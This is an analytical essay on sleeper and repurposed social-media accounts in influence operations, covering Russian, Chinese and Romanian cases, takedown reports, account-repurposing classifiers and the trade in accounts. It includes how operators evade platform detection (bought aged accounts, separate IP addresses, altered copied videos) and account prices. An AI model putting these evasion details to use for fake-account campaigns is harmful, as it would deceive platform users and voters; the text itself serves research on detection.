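In the Washington Post's *What's the Strategy of Russia's Internet Trolls?* (2018), four New York University researchers consider a rival explanation. They compared 556 of the agency's accounts, which had posted about 209,000 links between January and November 2016, with two samples of American users.

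| Share of links that led to | The agency's accounts | Politically engaged users | Random US users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local or regional news | 30% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Known junk news sites | 6% | 4% | 0.4% |

The researchers thought the agency probably favoured local news because Americans trust it. The accounts might have been sleepers, building a reputation for future campaigns. Or the agency might have wanted to increase polarisation by choosing real stories that confirmed partisan prejudices. Accounts posing as white conservatives tended to share local stories about crimes by minorities, while accounts posing as left-leaning and usually black activists emphasised police brutality. If polarisation was the purpose, the accounts had no waiting phase, because they were already spreading propaganda when they shared these true stories.

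The polarisation reading fits the partisan accounts well, because their slant showed in their posts. The sleeper reading seems better for the imitation newspapers. However, many of their tweets mentioned "Trump", "Clinton" or "#politics", so the agency was already using at least some of them to spread news about the election. A researcher could test the two readings by comparing the stories an imitation newspaper shared with everything the real local outlets published. A representative selection would favour the sleeper reading, while a large surplus of stories about crime and race would favour the polarisation reading.

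Most of the agency's imitation news accounts were aimed at Russian speakers. One of them, @NovostiSpb, gathered over 100,000 followers by posing as a St Petersburg news source. The German Marshall Fund thinks these accounts were meant to control the flow of information covertly, which they could do from the start. The American accounts may have been a reserve for later, or the agency's staff may just have been applying a familiar format to another country.

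Twitter might have been able to tell the agency's accounts from those of ordinary users by their unusually high share of local news. It could not have used this to tell fake local newspapers from real ones, because real local papers also link mostly to local news.

### Networks removed while they were still growing

On 27 October 2020, a week before the US presidential election, Facebook removed a small network, mostly on Instagram, run by people in Mexico and Venezuela. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) examined it for the network-analysis company Graphika in *The Case of the Inauthentic Reposting Activists*. The network started posting in Spanish in April and added English-language accounts in July. Its posts were about Latino identity, Black Lives Matter, feminism, the environment and positive thinking, and very few mentioned the election. The most popular account had just over 14,000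 followers, but 15 of the 22 Instagram accounts had fewer than 2,000.

Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the network appeared to be in "audience-building mode", because it invited users to react to its posts but didn't systematically promote any political message. Facebook began its investigation after the FBI supplied information about the network's activity elsewhere. Some of the people involved claimed to work for a firm called "Social CMS", which did not appear to exist, and others seemed not to know what they were part of. A few of the memes had appeared in earlier Internet Research Agency operations, but neither Facebook nor Graphika considered that enough to name an operator.

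The evidence that the Instagram accounts were sleepers is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Chicago newspaper, whose operator had a record of political manipulation. The invented employer and the FBI's interest make an innocent explanation unlikely, but they don't show what the operators planned to do with the audience. Some of the posts were also divisive, so the operators may already have been carrying out their plan.

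Meta reported three more networks, from Benin, Ghana and China, that it had removed in late 2024 before they built authentic audiences. They were already posting about politics, so they were not strictly sleepers. Accounts in the Chinese network, for example, posed as Tibetans abroad and criticised the Dalai Lama. The Ghanaian network's 33 Instagram accounts had about 880,000 followers, the vast majority of them outside Ghana, although the network was addressing Ghanaians. Meta took this as a sign that the operators had used fake engagement to look more successful than they were. Follower counts are therefore poor evidence that an account has spent its waiting phase earning trust, and the Chicago account's 19,000 followers may also have included fakes.

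### Spam accounts turned on Hong Kong

Building an audience takes time, so an operator facing a sudden crisis may buy old accounts instead. In August 2019, Twitter disclosed at least 936 accounts that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protests. Newcomb (2019) reported that a spam network of 200,000 accounts had helped amplify their messages.

In *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall*, Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019) analysed the data that Twitter released, assuming that Twitter had correctly attributed the accounts to China. Many of the accounts had previously belonged to spammers or marketers, and resellers offered such accounts for a few dollars or less. The accounts had posted in Indonesian, Arabic, English, Korean, Japanese and Russian, on subjects from British football to pornography. Half of the accounts were created after August 2017, and the oldest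 was created in 2007.

The new owners made little effort to hide the accounts' past. More than 630 tweets contained phrases such as "test new owner". On 2 October 2016, the owner of @SamanthxBerg, which had 14,000 followers, advertised the account for auction in Indonesian. Four days later, the buyer tweeted about being the new owner and asked if anyone wanted to be friends. Uren and colleagues call these accounts "repurposed", but many would not meet the stricter definition of Elmas and colleagues, which requires that the change of identity be concealed.

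If Twitter's attribution is right, many of these accounts had been spreading propaganda for two years before the protests, rather than waiting quietly for them. A campaign against Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman living in exile in the United States, involved 618 of the accounts. They posted at least 38,732 tweets about him, starting on 24 April 2017, five days after Interpol issued a notice for his arrest at China's request. One account posted the same attack 41 times, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour. The campaign about the protests was much smaller, with 112 accounts and about 1,600 of the 3.6 million tweets. Its first tweet appeared on 14 April 2019, and the number rose sharply on 14 June, as the protests were growing.

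DFRLab's *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019) found that the most retweeted accounts had posted in languages such as Arabic, English, Indonesian and Portuguese since 2011 but began posting in Chinese only in late 2018, some months before the first tweets about the protests. A platform that monitored accounts for sudden changes of language could have had a warning, but an ambiguous one, because an account bought by another spammer might also change language.

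Uren and colleagues inferred that the operators had bought established accounts because the situation in Hong Kong was changing too quickly for them to develop credible personas like those the Internet Research Agency had used in the United States. That seems plausible, but the campaign against Guo shows that the operators had two years to prepare better accounts and apparently didn't. They may have considered cheap spam accounts good enough.

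Twitter did not publish how it selected the accounts. It disclosed that the operators had accessed some of them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and others directly from IP addresses in mainland China that the authorities had left unblocked. The Strategist's *China’s information warfare darkens the doorstep of Twitter and Facebook* identified at least a couple of users who were probably bystanders. They had posted about China, 5G or security and had bought fake followers, which may have linked them to the operation.

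Operators still use accounts with somebody else's history. Meta found that Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for websites that imitate real news organisations, was using compromised Facebook Pages unrelated to politics or to the countries it was targeting. For example, it used a Page from Vietnam and another from the Philippines to try to run political advertisements about Germany and France, but Meta blocked the advertisements before anyone saw them. Such a sudden change of subject removes much of the advantage of a Page's age. The operators of the Benin network also turned to compromised accounts after Meta removed their first Pages.

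*How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports seven accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to Doppelganger websites, five of them created in 2011. One of them, @RRNmedia, had no visible tweets from before July 2023 and appeared to have replaced a suspended account with a similar name. The gap of nearly twelve years could mean that the account sat idle or that a buyer deleted an earlier owner's tweets. The researchers could not tell from outside whether someone had repurposed the account, and suggested that X investigate.

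### The disputed accounts in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% at the start of the month. On 4 December, the Romanian presidency published declassified intelligence notes about the campaign on TikTok, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the result. One of the notes contains an unusually specific allegation about sleeper accounts, which conflicts with TikTok's findings.

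The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts directly associated with Georgescu's campaign, which became very active two weeks before the vote. It reports that 797 older accounts in the network had very low activity, at 1%, until 11 November, when the whole network was "fully activated". The service found no shared IP addresses and considered this deliberate, since shared addresses often expose bots that run on common infrastructure.

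It is unclear when the 797 accounts were created. An unofficial English translation of the note describes them as "created since 2016", which could mean in any year from 2016 onwards. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, takes it to mean that they already existed in 2016 in its study *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). But TikTok did not launch outside China until 2017, so accounts that old would probably have come from Musical.ly, an app that TikTok absorbed in 2018.

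Even if the dates are right, the 797 accounts are only about 3% of the alleged network. The note does not include the service's method for measuring their activity, and low activity is common among people who use TikTok mainly to watch videos. Some of the account holders may have started posting in November because they liked a candidate in the election.

The lack of shared IP addresses doesn't settle the matter either. It makes a crude bot farm less likely, but a careful operator would give each account its own address, and thousands of separate supporters would mostly have different addresses too. If none of the 25,000 accounts shared an address, that would be slightly odd even for real people, because households and mobile networks often put several users behind one address. The service may have meant only that it saw no suspicious sharing. It also didn't explain in its note how it decided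 that these accounts formed one network when it couldn't link them through their infrastructure.

TikTok's public statements describe much smaller networks around Georgescu. In late November, TikTok (2024) rejected a separate allegation of 5,000 fake accounts, saying it had found no evidence for it. On 6 December, TikTok (2024) announced that it had disrupted a network operating from Romania, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers, the only one it had found up to then that focused on promoting Georgescu.

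Later that month, TikTok reported a separate network of 4,453 accounts operating from Turkey. By 7 January 2025 it had banned another 22,764 accounts it considered part of the network, for a total of 27,217. The accounts mainly promoted AUR, a different party, and "to a smaller extent" Georgescu. They posted comments under invented personas and averaged about three followers each. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a fake-engagement vendor to post the comments, but it did not know who.

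The total is close to 25,000, and some of the accounts described by the service and TikTok may well overlap. But neither published a list that would allow a comparison, and their descriptions differ. The intelligence note describes a network directly associated with Georgescu, while TikTok describes a commercial network working mostly for another party. The average of three followers suggests that nobody had spent years building an audience for these accounts. They could still have been aged accounts, but TikTok gave no creation dates.

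TikTok later denied the central allegation more directly, in a denial made public in February 2026 by *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, a staff report of the US House Judiciary Committee. The committee had subpoenaed documents from technology companies, and its staff used them to accuse the European Union of censorship. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok told both the European Commission and the Romanian government that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" that 25,000 accounts were working together. The report is partisan, but on this point it quotes TikTok. TikTok is in the best position to know because it has the server logs, but it also has an interest in denying the allegation because regulators may fine it for failing to control such a network.

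Both sides agree that supporters coordinated outside TikTok. On 28 November, TikTok gave the authorities data about a Telegram channel called @propagatorcg, and the Romanian Intelligence Service included the data in its note. The channel's organisers opened it on 15 June 2024. They told subscribers which videos, hashtags and emoji to post and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok identified 1,183 accounts that used the tag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 157 had registered after the channel opened, and 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. The rest belonged to real people who had volunteered. A channel like this can prompt thousands of genuine accounts to become active in the same fortnight, which could look from outside like a sleeper network being activated.

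TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the name "bogpr", paid $381,000 between 24 October and 24 November to users promoting Georgescu. The intelligence service put Peșchir's donations on TikTok at over a million euros.

Later inquiries have added detail about the campaign without confirming the 25,000 accounts. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traced Georgescu's growth to a network of Telegram channels that helped him reach 1.4 billion total views on TikTok. VIGINUM reported that clients of a Romanian marketing platform paid more than a hundred influencers to publish videos describing an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The influencers apparently did not realise whom they were helping. Their audiences already trusted them, so the organisers got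 the benefit of long-established accounts without owning them.

VIGINUM repeated the 25,000 figure but does not independently support it, because it relied mainly on what others had published, including the intelligence notes. It did its own technical investigation of FA Agency, a supposedly South African company that had offered influencers €1,000 for a video, and found links between the company and both an online casino marketing company and a Ukrainian advertising agency. VIGINUM left open who had commissioned the coordinated campaign, and noted that the Romanian authorities had only suggested a foreign actor.

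Romanian police arrested Peșchir in March 2025, and prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare. Prosecutors also charged Georgescu with six offences, but none concerned the TikTok campaign itself.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, under the Digital Services Act, to establish whether it had met its obligations to limit risks to the Romanian election. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reported that the case was still open in January 2026. It remained open on 8 October, when a Commission spokesman said officials were still requesting large amounts of information and evidence from TikTok. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that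 the company risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns how recommendations can draw users into harmful content, not the Romanian election.

Good evidence shows that volunteers, paid influencers and fake commenters all promoted Georgescu. The evidence that a single operator kept 797 accounts nearly idle for years and then activated them is weak. It comes from one short note, and the company that holds the logs disputes the network they supposedly belonged to. Independent investigators would need the list of accounts, with their creation dates and activity records, to check the claim.

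### A research centre that did real research

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two influence operations it named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers fake institutions and journalists more than social-media accounts, but the people behind both operations also built credibility before or while using it.

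*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators appeared to use a fabricated identity to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been their own original research. Meanwhile, the operators were trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

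The centre's employees were honest and did real research, so checking the quality of that research would not have exposed the centre. Their research subject was also remote from the operation's main aims. That would suit a sleeper, but the operators may have wanted the centre for other reasons, such as access to the experts its staff interviewed. In August 2026, OpenAI had exposed a Russian-run front with a weaker disguise, the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's website contained copied and misattributed academic work, which an outsider could in principle discover by searching for the original texts.

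The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social-media comments, which attracted little attention. The articles carried the operation's message from the beginning, so the operation had no harmless waiting phase. But each publication made the next pitch more plausible, because an editor who checked the contributor's record would have found articles in real outlets.

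The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators described the fake research centre and the recruitment of its researchers in these reports. They also claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish report about it.

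Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said that the operators had used AI to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught". Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* describes an earlier operation whose members also used AI to save themselves work, having ChatGPT write their internal performance reviews.

Operators' internal reports are unusually direct evidence because the operators explain in them what they are doing and why. An investigator studying the Chicago newspaper had to guess its purpose from its headlines. But people reporting to a superior have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. If investigators found a statement such as "we are holding these accounts for the election" in an internal report, it would be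 strong evidence of a plan but weaker evidence that the accounts were effective.

### What takedown reports leave out

In the cases where it is publicly known how investigators found the accounts, they did not start by identifying an account as a sleeper from its harmless behaviour.

| Accounts or organisation | Harmless phase | Switch to harmful use | How investigators found them |
|---|---|---|---|
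| Imitation US newspapers | At least two years for the Chicago account | None seen | Through links to the Internet Research Agency |
| Instagram network, 2020 | About six months | None seen | FBI information about activity elsewhere |
| Hong Kong spam accounts | Years of spam in other languages | From 2017 against Guo; from April 2019 against the protests | Twitter's investigation, by an unpublished method |
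| 797 Romanian accounts | Possibly years; disputed | Alleged on 11 November 2024 | Intelligence service, by an unpublished method |
| Social Research Center | Unclear | Operators ran other deceptions alongside it | The operators' ChatGPT accounts |

Meta found the Ghanaian network after OpenAI shared information about part of it, and found the Chinese network while checking whether a network it had removed in 2023 had returned. These investigations depended on a mistake or a connection that led back to the operator. Takedown reports therefore contain little information about sleepers whose operators made no such mistake.

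Takedown reports could greatly understate the share of sleeper accounts that are still waiting. In an invented example, 800 sleeper accounts are waiting and 200 have been activated. If platforms catch half of the activated accounts but only 2% of the waiting ones, the reports will describe 100 activated accounts and 16 waiting ones. Waiting accounts would then make up about 14% of the reported sleepers but 80% of all sleepers. Nobody knows the real catch rates, so the reports can't be used to estimate how many sleepers exist.

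Takedowns also cut waiting phases short. The Instagram network waited for at least six months, but its operators might have waited years longer if Facebook had not removed it. An average waiting time calculated from takedown reports would therefore be too low, and very patient operators may not appear in the reports at all.

Takedown reports also depend on how hard a platform looks and what it chooses to publish. Meta warns that its report does not reflect all its enforcement. In November 2023, Meta publicly named 90 accounts on X that were connected to networks it had removed from its own services. Researchers at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute found that X had removed only four of them by 16 February 2024, when the Washington Post wrote about the delay. X suspended 81 more about twelve days later. The researchers also found 21 similar accounts that Meta had not named. A count of removals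 on X would have shown a surge in February, although the accounts had been there for months.

The same problem affects conclusions about which tactics work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years and says those that place material in real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake social-media accounts. OpenAI can only compare operations that used its models and that it caught, and a successful network of fake accounts might be less likely to be among them, though the pattern may still hold in general.

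Takedown reports are also a poor basis for measuring a detector's errors. They describe the accounts that a platform removed, but not the similar-looking accounts that investigators cleared. Without those, nobody outside the platform can calculate a false positive rate. Platforms can also remove accounts by mistake, as happened to the bystanders in the Hong Kong data, and a detector trained on the removed accounts will learn to repeat those mistakes.

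The operator's intent is the hardest thing to establish. If a platform removes an account during its waiting phase, nobody will see what the operator would have done with it. The operator may have had no definite plan, or may have meant to sell the account, as the owner of @SamanthxBerg did. The platform would get better evidence by waiting until the account was activated, but that would also let the operation go ahead. Platforms reasonably prefer to remove the account, so the intent behind many suspected sleepers will remain unknown.

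## Archive studies of accounts that changed identity

Archives of many ordinary profiles include innocent accounts for comparison, which takedown reports lack. Researchers can search these archives for accounts that changed identity and count those that only changed their name. Elmas and colleagues did this for Twitter, using data from 2011 to 2020.

### Nine years of Twitter profiles

The data came from the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. Each tweet includes a snapshot of its author's profile at that moment, and each retweet also includes a snapshot of the retweeted account's profile. The archive contains 446 million user ids, which stay the same when an owner changes everything else. Popular accounts appear often because many people retweet them, but an idle aged account may not appear at all. Of 83,481 accounts that Twitter had linked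 to state-backed operations in 16 countries, only 38,426 were in the archive.

Every example of repurposing that Elmas and colleagues had studied involved a new screen name (the name after the @ sign), so they kept only the 59 million accounts (13.3%) that had changed theirs. This filter would miss an account bought by an operator who kept its neutral screen name.

To train and test a classifier, they needed examples that people had judged. Annotators compared the last snapshot under the old screen name with the first under the new one, and decided whether the account now seemed to belong to someone else or had substantially rebranded itself. They worked on two sets of accounts:

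| | Repurposed | Not repurposed | Unsure or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked accounts | 512 | 910 | 254 |
| Popular accounts (at least 5,000 followers), first round | 562 | 127 | 311 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, with 1.0 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.80 on a sample of the state-linked accounts and 0.66 on the popular accounts, or 0.81 on the popular accounts after leaving out cases that either annotator found unclear. With a third annotator who had no expertise, a similar measure for three people was 0.46 on the popular accounts. If people who see both profiles disagree this often, a classifier's error rate depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

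Annotators for Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts that started as politically neutral personal profiles and later described themselves as, for example, patriots or conservatives. The researchers called this change stealthy and potentially malicious, but labelled the accounts "not repurposed" because each still appeared to belong to the same person. Their figures therefore leave out sleepers that build credibility under one persona and then use it for politics.

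### What repurposed accounts had in common

Repurposed accounts had more followers on average than accounts that had only changed their name. The averages were 14,007 and 6,579 among the state-linked accounts, and 327,431 and 139,237 among the popular ones. Some repurposed accounts had grown through follow-back schemes, in which users promise to follow anyone who follows them. The hashtag #FF, which such schemes use, appeared in the sampled tweets of 81 of 1,595 repurposed accounts and 9 of 1,385 others. The true numbers are probably higher, because the archive holds only 1% of tweets.

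Deleted tweets were a more common sign. The account's tweet count fell in 32% of repurposings, compared with 5% of other name changes. A fall is useful evidence, but if 1% of name changes were repurposings, it would raise the probability of repurposing to only about 6%.

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *Disinformation Warfare*, give a reason to look at the size of the deletion as well. They compared about 1,000 Internet Research Agency accounts with 1,000 random Twitter users between January 2016 and September 2017:

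| | The agency's accounts | Random users |
|---|---|---|
| Changed screen name | 9% | 19% |
| Deleted any tweets | 13% | 27% |
| Median share of tweets deleted, among those that deleted | 9.7% | 0.1% |

Ordinary users changed names and deleted tweets more often than the trolls did, but the trolls deleted in large batches. The first two rows may exaggerate the difference, because Zannettou and colleagues had 96,000 tweets from the random users and only 27,000 from the trolls, so they had more chances to catch an ordinary user making a change. That imbalance doesn't explain the third row as easily.

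They call this wiping of an account a "reset". One account first posed as a news outlet called "Pen_Air". It became "Blacks4DTrump" in September 2016 and grew from 1,200 followers to nearly 9,000 over the next 11 months. In August 2017 its operator deleted almost all its tweets and gave it the persona of a Texan patriot, "southlonestar2". *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a study of troll accounts on Reddit, describes a typical campaign in which the operator behaves normally for a while, pushes a narrative, and then may reset the account. An account that appears to be waiting for its first campaign may therefore have already been used in one.

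The repurposed state-linked accounts were more likely than the others to have been dormant for a long time before changing identity. Elmas and colleagues suggest that the owners had lost interest and sold these accounts, or that hackers had taken them over without the owners noticing. The researchers did not find the same pattern among popular accounts, so dormancy is a weak signal in general.

### How the classifier works

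The classifier compares snapshots of an account from before and after a screen-name change. Elmas and colleagues built it from four kinds of evidence.

1. **Edit distance.** The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a number between 0 and 1:

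$$
D=\frac{\operatorname{lev}(a_{\text{old}},a_{\text{new}})}{\max(|a_{\text{old}}|,|a_{\text{new}}|)}.
$$

Changing "Jane Doe" to "Jane Brown" takes four edits, and the longer name has ten characters, so *D* is 0.4. The first, simple classifier flagged an account if *D* exceeded 0.721 for the name and 0.742 for the description.

2. **Text similarity.** Honest users who change their name and description completely often leave some link to the past, such as an old screen name or an e-mail address. This step looks for shared words and long shared strings, and uses a language model to compare the meanings of the two profiles.

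3. **Metadata.** The classifier checks for changes in the website, location and profile picture, compares the numbers of followers and tweets, and measures the time between snapshots.

4. **Style.** A language model converts the tweets from before and after the change into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the text, in case a new owner writes differently.

The best classifier using these features was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The F1 scores in the table combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 100%.

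| Evidence used | F1, state-linked | AUROC, popular | Recall, popular | False positive rate, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 94.0% | 0.785 | 92.3% | 55.1% |
| Edit distance and style | 93.1% | 0.732 | 87.3% | 51.4% |
| Edit distance and text similarity | 92.8% | 0.884 | 92.7% | 37.4% |
| All four | 94.5% | 0.848 | 90.5% | 35.5% |

Even edit distance alone worked well on the state-linked accounts, because a drastic change of name and description nearly always meant that the account had been repurposed. Many owners of popular accounts reinvent their profiles for ordinary reasons. Text similarity helped most with popular accounts, because it picks up the traces that honest owners leave. Style alone did poorly, possibly because a 1% sample contains too few tweets from each account.

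The classifier still wrongly flagged a religious page that kept changing its name and quoting different texts, although a human could see that its purpose was the same. It also missed some repurposed accounts because the old and new profiles both contained stock phrases such as "Follow us".

### What a flag is worth

The version with edit distance and text similarity had a precision of 92% on the popular accounts, which sounds excellent for a detector that flags 37% of innocent cases. The explanation is the base rate. About 82% of the popular accounts with a clear label were repurposed, so there were few innocent accounts to flag. Keeping recall at 92.7% and the false positive rate at 37.4%, precision changes as follows:

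| Share of accounts that are repurposed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 82% | 92% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 1% | 2.4% |

In the last row, 10,000 accounts would include 100 repurposed ones. The classifier would catch 93 of them and wrongly flag about 3,700 others.

That row is too pessimistic as a forecast for Twitter as a whole. The popular accounts were in the test only because the first classifier had already flagged them for drastic changes, so the 37.4% false positive rate applies to unusually hard cases. Most people who change their screen name change little else, so a classifier can easily rule them out. If, for illustration, only 5% of innocent name changes were drastic enough to pass the first classifier and every repurposing passed, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.9%. If one in a hundred name changes were a repurposing, a third of flags would then be correct.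 The 37.4% is also imprecise, because the annotators found only 127 clear negatives in the first round, and it excludes the cases they could not settle.

Elmas and colleagues ran their improved classifier on 1.57 million popular accounts that were active in the first half of 2020. It flagged 106,548 of them, or 6.8%, for a total of 180,689 suspected changes of identity. When annotators examined 1,000 accounts flagged by the first classifier, they confirmed 56%, rejected 13% and could not decide on the rest. The improved classifier should do better, but many of the 106,548 accounts would probably remain disputed after a human check. Elmas and colleagues say such a check should always accompany the classifier.

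By May 2022, Twitter had suspended 20.7% of the flagged accounts, and another 7.3% had been deleted. Twitter's rules did not explicitly forbid repurposing, so the low suspension rate doesn't show that the flags were wrong. Repurposing may also have been harmless in many cases, since the definition includes a page about cats that becomes one about fitness.

### A base rate from YouTube

In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) measured how common repurposing is on YouTube, where every channel has a permanent id. They took snapshots of about 1.4 million channels around January 2025 and again in late March. In that time, 10,200 changed their handle, YouTube's equivalent of a screen name. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, compared the old and new profiles and labelled 3,584 of these channels as repurposed. After checking a tenth of the labels by hand and correcting for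 errors, they estimated that about 0.25% of all the channels were repurposed in three months.

Their detector had a false positive rate of 4.9% and missed 3.8% of repurposed channels. Because a third of the channels it examined were repurposed, about nine in ten of its flags were right. If it made errors at the same rates on all 1.4 million channels, where repurposing is much rarer, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. Checking first for a changed handle takes almost no effort and rules out most of the channels that weren't repurposed.

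The same shortcut would help less on Twitter, where Elmas and colleagues found that repurposing was extremely rare even among accounts that changed their screen name. YouTube users may change handles less casually. The two teams also defined repurposing differently, with Cuevas and colleagues counting any channel as repurposed if it had no perceivable link to its former identity.

Some traits of repurposed Twitter accounts also don't hold on YouTube. In the general YouTube sample, repurposed channels averaged 34,000 subscribers, compared with 103,000 for other channels. They averaged 120 days between videos, compared with 72 for other channels, but repurposed channels from a marketplace averaged only 18 days. Irregular gaps between uploads predicted repurposing in both groups, although deleted videos could have created some of those gaps.

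### The trade in accounts and its prices

Cuevas and colleagues also followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed on Fameswap, a marketplace for accounts. Over about five months, 1,024 of them changed identity, typically about a month after being listed. Of these, 545 later posted about subjects that YouTube's policies treat as sensitive, including politics, news and cryptocurrency. Their audiences kept growing on average, so most subscribers either did not notice the change or did not mind. YouTube removed repurposed channels no faster than other channels listed for sale.

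Buyers can also use such accounts in groups. *Ready-to-(ab)use* (Mazza, Cola and Tesconi, 2022) tracked changes to the profiles and tweets of more than 60,000 fake Twitter accounts found for sale on an underground market between June 2019 and July 2021. Only 23,579 of them tweeted in 2020, so most were idle or not yet under observation that year. Among the accounts that tweeted, Mazza and colleagues identified four coordinated campaigns, including one that tried to influence political debate in Buenos Aires and others that promoted cryptocurrency scams or counterfeit goods. The same market supplied both propagandists and swindlers, so a purchase alone is weak evidence of which kind of buyer made it.

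The premium for an account with a history varies greatly by platform. The University of Cambridge index gives the average price of a phone verification for a new account in the year to July 2025, and *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* gives median asking prices for existing accounts in 2024:

| Platform | Verification for a new account | Existing account |
|---|---|---|
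| X | $0.10 | $17 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 |
| YouTube | – | $759 |

At these prices, 100 existing X accounts would cost $1,700, so money is not much of an obstacle to a government. Of the accounts for sale whose profiles the researchers could inspect, more than 70% were less than about three and a half years old. Asking prices can be far above what buyers pay. The average asking price for a YouTube channel on Fameswap was $5,400, while the average sale price, where public, was $731, although Cuevas and colleagues suspect that sales with public prices are mostly of smaller channels.

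Verification prices vary more by country than by platform. They averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. Quality also varies by vendor. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

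The researchers also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Average prices rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered anywhere can post about any election. The increases suggest that some operators buy accounts shortly before elections. Accounts bought two years earlier would not affect these prices, so the index cannot show how many sleeper accounts are dormant.

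### What researchers can still measure

The Twitter study would be hard to repeat today. In 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its interface for academic researchers, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, its main tool for studying public posts (Mimizuka, 2025, *Post-Post-API Age*). Official access can also fail. YouTube approved Cuevas and colleagues for its research programme, but a fault with their access key was fixed only after the study period, so they collected the data with an ordinary archiving tool.

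Since November 2025, X's "About this account" page has shown how many times an account has changed its username and when it last did so, according to NDTV's *X's "About This Account" Feature Faces Accuracy Complaints By Users*. The page also shows the country or region where X believes the account is based. Researchers cannot learn the earlier usernames from the number of changes, so they cannot tell whether a user only changed their surname or the account took on a new identity.

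In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used this page to study 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. Accounts that X placed abroad were about 15 percentage points more likely to have changed their username. They also posted more about scams and cryptocurrency, but did not lean further left or right. After X revealed the locations, their activity fell by 13% relative to accounts whose claims matched. It fell by 22% among accounts that had changed their username and by 8% among the rest. Some of these people may have moved abroad or used a VPN, so the results describe suspicious accounts as a group and do not identify sleepers.

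Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that publishing users' locations endangers journalists and activists who have fled their countries, and calls on X to remove the feature or let users opt out. A full public history of account names would be more useful for detecting repurposed accounts, but it would also expose people who changed their names for safety.

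Researchers can still build new archives. According to X's documentation, an approved developer can look up an account's id, name, description, creation date, and follower and tweet counts. Researchers who copied these details regularly could compare names, descriptions and tweet counts as Elmas and colleagues did, but they would see only changes made after the copying began.

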